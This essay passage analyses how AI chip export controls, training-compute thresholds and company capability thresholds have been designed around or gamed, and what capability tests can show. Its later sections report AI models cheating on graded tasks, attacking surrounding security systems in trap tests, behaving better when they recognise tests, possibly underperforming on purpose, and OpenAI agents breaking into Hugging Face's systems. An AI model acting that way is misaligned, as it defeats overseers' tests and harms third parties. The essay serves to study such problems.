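The treaty's numerical limits lasted only as long as the political relationship did. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and they did not resume after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration set no new limits.

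## How have legal limits on AI chips and training compute held up?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, twice responded with versions that fell just inside the limits. The first version lost very little that mattered. After the United States tightened the rule, Nvidia's second version lost most of the chip's calculating speed, so the new rule achieved more even though Nvidia designed around it too. Limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, are newer, and crossing them mostly triggers requirements for tests and safety reports. Changes in how developers build models have weakened these limits, and would have done so even if nobody had tried to avoid the law.

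### The 2022 limits and the A800

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Their combined performance therefore depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast it passes data to the others. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they were fast in both respects, and it planned to refuse most applications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule, describes the aim as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

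A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits, one for calculating speed and one for data transfer. Officials scored calculating speed by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16, or 4,992. The limit for data transfer was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). The A100 transferred data at exactly that speed.

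Nvidia therefore had to change only one of them. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but transferred data at 400 GB/s. It did the same with its newer H100, which scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The Chinese version, the H800, kept that score but transferred data at 400 GB/s instead of 900.

Both redesigns were lawful, and they left Chinese buyers with most of what they wanted. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by having chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model released in December 2024 that rivalled leading American models on many tests. Like the American rifles that lost a bayonet mount in 1994, a chip that just passed the 2022 rule could still do most of what the government feared.

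### The 2023 revision and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. Both the A800 and the H800 then needed one. According to Head Topics' news explainer *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, the revision was meant to stop designers selling products engineered to fall just below the earlier thresholds.

BIS also introduced a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips, each scoring under 4,800, for a customer to combine. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, any chip scoring at least 1,600 now faced the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more. A lower band covered chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.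 BIS said chips below the old limits had been "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. Its area of roughly 814 square millimetres gave it a density of about 2.9, also below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 really was slower, whereas some French firms had apparently only claimed to have 49 employees. The chip calculated at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so a buyer needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

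Nvidia preserved the features that the new rule did not restrict. The H20's links to other chips ran at 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100's, and its memory supplied data at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters most when a finished model is producing text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new word or part of a word. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them. From late 2024, developers got better answers by having models write out long chains of reasoning first, which made the same chip more useful.

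Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control the new chip the next day. The government took until April 2025, under President Trump, to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Three months later the administration reversed its position and assured Nvidia that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

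The April requirement covered a named product and anything comparable, with no general numerical limit. This made it harder for Nvidia to design a chip just inside the rule, but a decision about one product was also easy to undo.

### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. The following month BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such sales and began reviewing applications case by case for chips that scored under 21,000 and had a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, launched more than a year earlier, scores about 20,900, so in this case officials seem to have set the limit to fit an existing chip.

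The new policy limited the number of chips as well as their speed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to pass independent testing in the United States and faced a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by an Nvidia lawyer, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in advance, and Nvidia collected edits from the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), which describes the summary, adds that it was unclear whether officials adopted any of the edits.

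| Date | Rule | Chip | Chip's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed if score is at least 4,800 and links are at least 600 GB/s | A100 | 4,992; 600 GB/s |
| October 2022 | Same | A800 | 4,992; 400 GB/s |
| October 2022 | Same | H800 | About 15,800; 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Controls from a score of 4,800, with lower bands from 2,400 (density 1.6) and 1,600 (density 3.2) | H20 | 2,368; density about 2.9 |
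| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 and chips matching its memory or link speed | H20 | Memory about 4,000 GB/s; links 900 GB/s |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review if score is under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 GB/s | H200 | About 15,800; 4,800 GB/s |
| January 2026 | Same | MI325X (AMD) | About 20,900; 6,000 GB/s |

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, but few arrived at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was restricting imports too, to encourage its companies to buy Chinese processors. The first deliveries that Beijing approved reached ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200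 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company had to keep most of the chips it was allowed to buy outside the mainland.

By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the previous quarter, and that it gave no reason for stopping. The US kept its policy of case-by-case review. In late November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

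### Renting and smuggling

For years, a Chinese company could also legally use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country's data centre. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Renting therefore avoided the rule without breaking it, and gave Chinese developers the computing power the rule was meant to deny them.

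The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route in November 2026 with a rule whose stated purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to chips with a combined score of more than 12,000,000, equal to about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that share work count together, so a provider cannot stay under the limit just by dividing chips between them.

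The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers. Its exceptions include "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what an online shop shows a customer (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one.

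Smuggling evades the export limits on AI chips, and the evidence for it comes mostly from prosecutions and estimates. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. US authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, on suspicion that some of them went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but in November 2026 the US government put it on a trade blacklist. The total scale of smuggling is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

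Renting computing power abroad, which was legal, may have been a much larger gap in the controls than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which cites the forecast, notes that the November rule now threatens both sources.

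### What the chip controls achieved

The best evidence that the controls restrained China is the gap between the chips it could buy and the ones it wanted. From late 2023, the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could legally import without a special licence was far slower for training than the one its American competitors used. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, although he may have wanted to emphasize how much his company had achieved with limited resources.

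Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing used for AI, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. American companies were also spending more, so export controls can explain only part of the gap.

The export controls did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models, as DeepSeek's V3 showed. They also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and by 2026 the Chinese government was protecting those chipmakers with its own import limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the import limits are consistent with his argument.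 On this evidence, the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China for several years, and the 2023 rule had a larger effect than the 2022 one.

### What the training-compute laws count

A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations that all the chips perform during training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Developers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are calculations such as addition and multiplication on numbers with a decimal point.

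Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter used on each word fragment, two to process the fragment and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per fragment and read 14.8 trillion fragments, so its main training run took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24, operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it or to have a similar impact, so developers have less reason to stay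 just under the threshold.

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large, general dataset. The EU also counts fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks, and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

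The Commission can change the EU's training compute threshold without a new act of parliament. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes by the developer. Unlike the EU's rules, its definition does not mention computation used to generate training data. Developers of models above this threshold must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic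 risks. From 2027 a state agency must advise the legislature each year on whether the definitions need updating.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost for the models it covered. It also covered some cheaper models that had learned from a model above those thresholds. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act close to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and a $500 million revenue test.

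### Why training compute is becoming a worse proxy

None of these laws counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choose the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation per answer, though the difference will vary between tasks. Chips like the H20 are well suited to this kind of computation, so the 2023 chip rule has the same gap as the training-compute laws.

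Developers also use distillation, in which a small model gains abilities by training on the answers of a large one. They do this because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then 10^24 on a small one that learns from it. The small model may be much better than other models trained with 10^24 operations, but the law does not normally count the large model's training toward the small model's total. The original New York bill was unusual in addressing distillation directly.

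Reusing a finished model causes a similar problem. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The limit spares thousands of small firms that make minor changes. It is based on the assumption that small amounts of training make small differences, which is often but not always true. Some methods require hardly any training. The Japanese company Sakana AI, for instance, combined existing models into new ones that scored higher on tests than the models they came from.

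The clearest sign that training compute was becoming a worse guide to capability came from OpenAI's models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February, though OpenAI has published neither total. GPT-5 was more capable on most tests. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it could get better results faster by putting more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. If the estimate is right, a legal threshold set between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

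Training compute became a weaker guide to a model's ability because engineers found better methods. They would have looked for those methods without any regulation, so this is not strictly a case of Goodhart's law. For a legislator the effect is much the same, except that punishing avoidance would not help.

A fixed compute limit also covers more models every year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train leading models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the successor to a model that uses a tenth of the limit today will exceed it in less than two years. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, a level that only GPT-4 and perhaps a few others had reached two years before. Models below the limit are also becoming more capable, because better algorithms let developers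 do more with the same compute.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued early and in detail against limits on training compute in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary, she called them shortsighted because they ignore improvements made when a model is used and assume a stable link between training compute and ability. She recommended that governments that keep a threshold adjust it as the field changes and combine it with other measures of risk.

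The policy writer Dean Ball added an economic argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Some banking rules get stricter as a bank grows, so they work against its wish to grow, but compute is a cost that companies want to cut anyway. A French firm gave up profit by staying small, whereas a developer that trains the same model with less compute saves money and also escapes the law. Ball pointed out that export controls had given Chinese developers another reason to economise, and V3 supported his point eight months later.

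Ball disliked both of a government's options for setting a compute threshold. Continually raising it to follow the largest models would limit the law to a few big companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies would soon reach the same abilities with less computation. Leaving it unchanged would gradually bring much of the industry under the law.

Supporters reply that the compute threshold is a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and was never meant to decide which ones are dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it this way and says governments should update it. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, others can check it afterwards, and the cost of a very large training run keeps universities and small companies out of the law's reach. The number of people using a model,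 by contrast, is known only after its release.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024, argues that replacing compute thresholds with a general requirement to test for dangerous abilities would be worse for small companies, because every new model would need testing, including thousands that could not possibly be dangerous. It proposes testing every model above the threshold and restricting only those that fail. It concedes that models that reason for longer could fall below the threshold, and suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model, or adding a clause for models of similar ability.

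Transformer's case relied partly on the best language models always being the ones trained with the most compute, which was probably no longer true once GPT-5 appeared. This matters less for a filter than for a ban. GPT-5 was probably still well above the EU's threshold, so it would have faced the same tests as GPT-4.5. V3 was below the threshold, but the Commission has the power to designate such a model. A law that banned everything above 10^25 operations and allowed everything below it would have no second stage to correct these errors.

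The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball accepted that governments could still require reports from developers at the largest scales, and the California and New York laws consist mainly of such requirements. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because it used cost and compute to determine which models to regulate. A year later he accepted a compute threshold with lighter duties when he signed SB 53.

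### Whether developers have stayed below a line

It is unclear whether any developer has kept a model below one of these thresholds because of the law. Ball argued that thresholds would give developers another reason to use less compute, and an article in Transformer described it as very unlikely that a company would secretly train a very large model. Neither names a company that changed its plans. Both were written before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025 and before California's law existed.

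Such a case would be hard to recognise because many developers do not publish their training compute, so nobody can draw the kind of chart that showed the French firms clustering at 49 employees. A company that trained a smaller model could also say, often truthfully, that it did so to save money. Epoch's explanation of GPT-5 involves speed and results, not regulation.

The current laws also give most developers little to gain by staying below the threshold. Tests and reports cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model can cost to train, so only developers already close to the threshold would have much reason to get below it. A ban would impose a far greater burden. By the earlier formula for firms near a size limit, a burden 100 times as large would tempt developers up to ten times as far above the threshold to move below it.

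## Would limits on what an AI system can do be harder to game?

A limit on what an AI system can do would be harder to avoid than a limit on training compute, because a developer could not escape it by building the same system with less compute. But someone has to design a test for the dangerous ability, and at present AI companies mostly write and run the tests for their own models. Testing also has to wait until the system exists, so the warning comes later than it would with a compute limit.

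In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez predicts that policymakers working without lawyers will choose compute limits, and that companies will then game them. She would instead ban precursor capabilities such as autonomous replication, scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception, though she offers these as illustrations, not formal proposals. She wants each capability defined precisely enough for strict liability, which would make a company liable for crossing the line regardless of its intent.

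### From a capability to a pass mark

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. To test for it, a regulator first has to define the steps involved, which might be getting money, renting a server, copying the model's files, starting the copy, and keeping it running when somebody tries to shut it down. Engineers would build a simulation of these steps and run the system through it many times. The regulator would then choose a pass mark, the result at which the ban applies.

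The success rate a law uses as its threshold can determine whether a system is banned. Suppose a system completes each of five steps 80 per cent of the time, and success at one step does not affect the next. It completes all five in 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, of runs. A law that banned systems succeeding in at least half their runs would allow this one. A law that banned systems succeeding at least once in ten runs would have a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.67^10) of catching it. The stricter rule makes sense if a system in real use could keep trying unnoticed, but the looser rule might be enough if one failed attempt would alert its owners.

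A test also needs enough runs to rule out a low success rate. If a system fails all 20 of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row, which is expensive if each run lasts days.

Testers also decide what help the system gets. A model with a week, a web browser and instructions from an expert will do more than the same model with an hour and a single prompt, so a developer that wants a low score has reason to prefer the second test. The law would also have to specify which version of the model to test. A company might submit one that refuses dangerous requests, but users sometimes find ways around refusals, and someone who stole a copy of the model might remove the refusals altogether.

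Some of Hernandez's examples are also hard to separate from ordinary usefulness. A good business assistant might earn money and rent computers, so a test for resource acquisition would need to distinguish that from theft or fraud. The companies had no finished test for replication either. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy update listed autonomous replication among the areas where the company was still working out how the harm might happen and how to measure the ability.

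### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open up new ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

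OpenAI's cybersecurity levels depend on zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use flaws the software's makers don't know about. A model is High if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. It is Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws, at every level of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Neither level includes a number, so somebody has to decide how many systems are "many" and how secure a "hardened" one is.

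In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself).

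On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. Experts also set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found ways to run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

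None of these results exactly matches the definition. A company that wanted to stay below Critical could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. To its credit, OpenAI looked at all the evidence together and took the more cautious view. But Critical status required safeguards without preventing a release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

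Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the disallowed requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's published benchmark results came from a version with fewer restrictions, so a regulator who tested only the ordinary version would have seen a less capable model.

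The safeguards were expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The immediate reason for the two-week pause was that OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's account of its safety reviews, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra.

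### When the company owns the threshold

OpenAI sets its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can change the consequences of crossing them. The Decoder reports that an internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but that management decides. In November 2026 OpenAI added that a safety committee of its foundation's board oversees such decisions. The committee has some distance from the managers who want to launch a product, but it belongs to the same organisation.

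OpenAI has changed the consequences it attaches to its risk levels. In its first *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in 2023, it promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it said in the April 2025 revision that it might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The two versions are not exactly comparable, because the earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the later levels describe what the model can do.

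*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the 2025 version as not much of a commitment and said OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. That question remained largely open until Astra approached the Critical level. OpenAI then chose the safeguards while it had a valuable model waiting for release, and by 18 August it was rewriting the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for the assessments, which OpenAI denies.

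Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help better-equipped groups make new weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but decided that it had not reached CB-2. These statements may both be true, since a model could save experts a great deal of time without enabling them to create a new weapon. But where to draw the line between the two is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic drew it for its own model.

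Anthropic also changed what would happen at a threshold. In its earlier policy, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the change makes the limit weakest when competition is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

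TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, obtained by Politico. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Although these thresholds are exact numbers, officials would have to forecast whether a model would cause that much harm, and a company could dispute the forecast. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety campaigners said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

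The companies have sometimes acted on their own limits. OpenAI declared a model Critical and delayed work on it, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026 to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Both did this while competing for customers and investors. But a company that can rewrite a rule doesn't need to look for a loophole in it. French employers couldn't change the threshold of 50 that Parliament had set, so to stay under it they had to keep their declared headcount at 49.

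A public regulator would stop the company from moving the threshold and would hold its rivals to the same rule. OpenAI seems to want at least a shared rule. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), it complained of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". But a regulator would also make crossing the threshold more consequential. If reaching Critical had made Astra illegal, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to argue about the meaning of "many".

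### Cheating and test recognition

Even an honest and independent tester can get very different results from one model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher when those runs count as successes than when they count as failures.

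The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a law banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal by one method and illegal by the other two. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so only the lowest estimate falls within the range it trusts.

There is no obviously correct way to score the cheating. If a model finds a flaw in the marking program instead of doing the task, a customer who wanted the task done would call that a failure. A regulator worried about hacking might call it a success, because it shows that the model can find and exploit flaws in someone else's software. The right scoring method depends on the danger the law is meant to address, so the legislature or the regulator would need to choose it before seeing the results.

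Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run. The researchers measured it from the model's written reasoning, so they would have missed any awareness the model did not write down. They also found that models took fewer secret, unauthorised actions when they believed they were being tested, so a good test result may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

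Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, whereas an AI model can learn during training to recognise when it is being tested, without anyone intending it. That makes intent a poor basis for liability and supports Hernandez's preference for strict liability. It also makes tests less reliable, even when the developer is trying to be honest.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set traps for models by giving them very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests in one setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training. That may be right, but a model that had become better at spotting traps would produce the same result.

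Evaluation awareness is less of a problem in tests of skill. A model that knows it is being watched can behave well to appear honest, but it can't appear to break into a hardened browser without doing it. A success therefore proves that the model has the ability. A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have underperformed deliberately. Tests of skill are therefore most useful for showing that a model is dangerous, but a ban also needs some way to show that other models are not.

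### Early limits and accurate limits

Developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. A limit based on capability can therefore stop a release or further training, but it can't prevent the first dangerous model from being built. Someone may copy that model before its developer discovers what it can do, and copies are hard to recall. Testing can also be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability at the time.

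A compute limit can apply while a company is still ordering chips and planning a training run, but compute is only a rough measure of danger.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that falls between the two. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Testers calculate the log-perplexity by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then reversing the sign. A lower number means better predictions. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent (e^−0.99) to more than 45 per cent (e^−0.8).

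Developers can track this number while a model is still in pre-training, before they know what it will be able to do. Pachocki wants them to agree not to exceed a certain score until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a compute limit, this limit would catch a developer that got the same predictions from less computation. He did not say what the first limit should be.

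Perplexity has some of the same weaknesses as compute. Pachocki acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, that letting a model reason before it answers greatly increases its abilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from methods other than lowering perplexity, so a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have missed most of it.

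Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the text used for the test and on how each company divides text into tokens. A developer under a legal limit could look for the combination of text and tokenization method that gave it the score that suited it best. Nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at a given score. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach the best possible predictions, so a limit that seemed cautious could take effect too late. OpenAI accepts that perplexity would need to be used with other tests, and that interpreting the standards would take some judgement.

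The best case for combining early and late limits is that they fail in different ways. A regulator can use a compute limit to identify large training runs before they begin, which leaves time to require secure facilities and tests at intervals during training. The results can then determine whether training continues and whether the company may release the model. An older OpenAI post on governing superintelligence similarly proposed international inspection of any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also set out principles for legislation that would apply at several stages. As Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*, these include a risk assessment before training, independent testing, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can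 help build its successor. The wait would give testers time to find abilities they had missed.

A law that combines a compute limit with a capability test catches more dangerous models if exceeding either one triggers the ban than if a model must exceed both. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated. A ban on models that exceed both limits catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, while a ban on models that exceed either catches 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99 per cent. The first American chip rule covered only chips with both a high calculating speed and a high transfer speed, and Nvidia escaped it by reducing one of them.

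The 99 per cent figure depends on the regulator testing every model, which would be slow and expensive. It would be cheaper to test only the models above a compute limit, as Transformer proposed, and let the regulator call in unusually capable smaller ones, as the European Commission already can. The regulator would miss some small models and call in others only after they were in use. A ban on models that exceeded either limit would also stop some large models that posed little danger, unless their developers had a way to show that they were safe.

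## When does a partly avoided ban still work?

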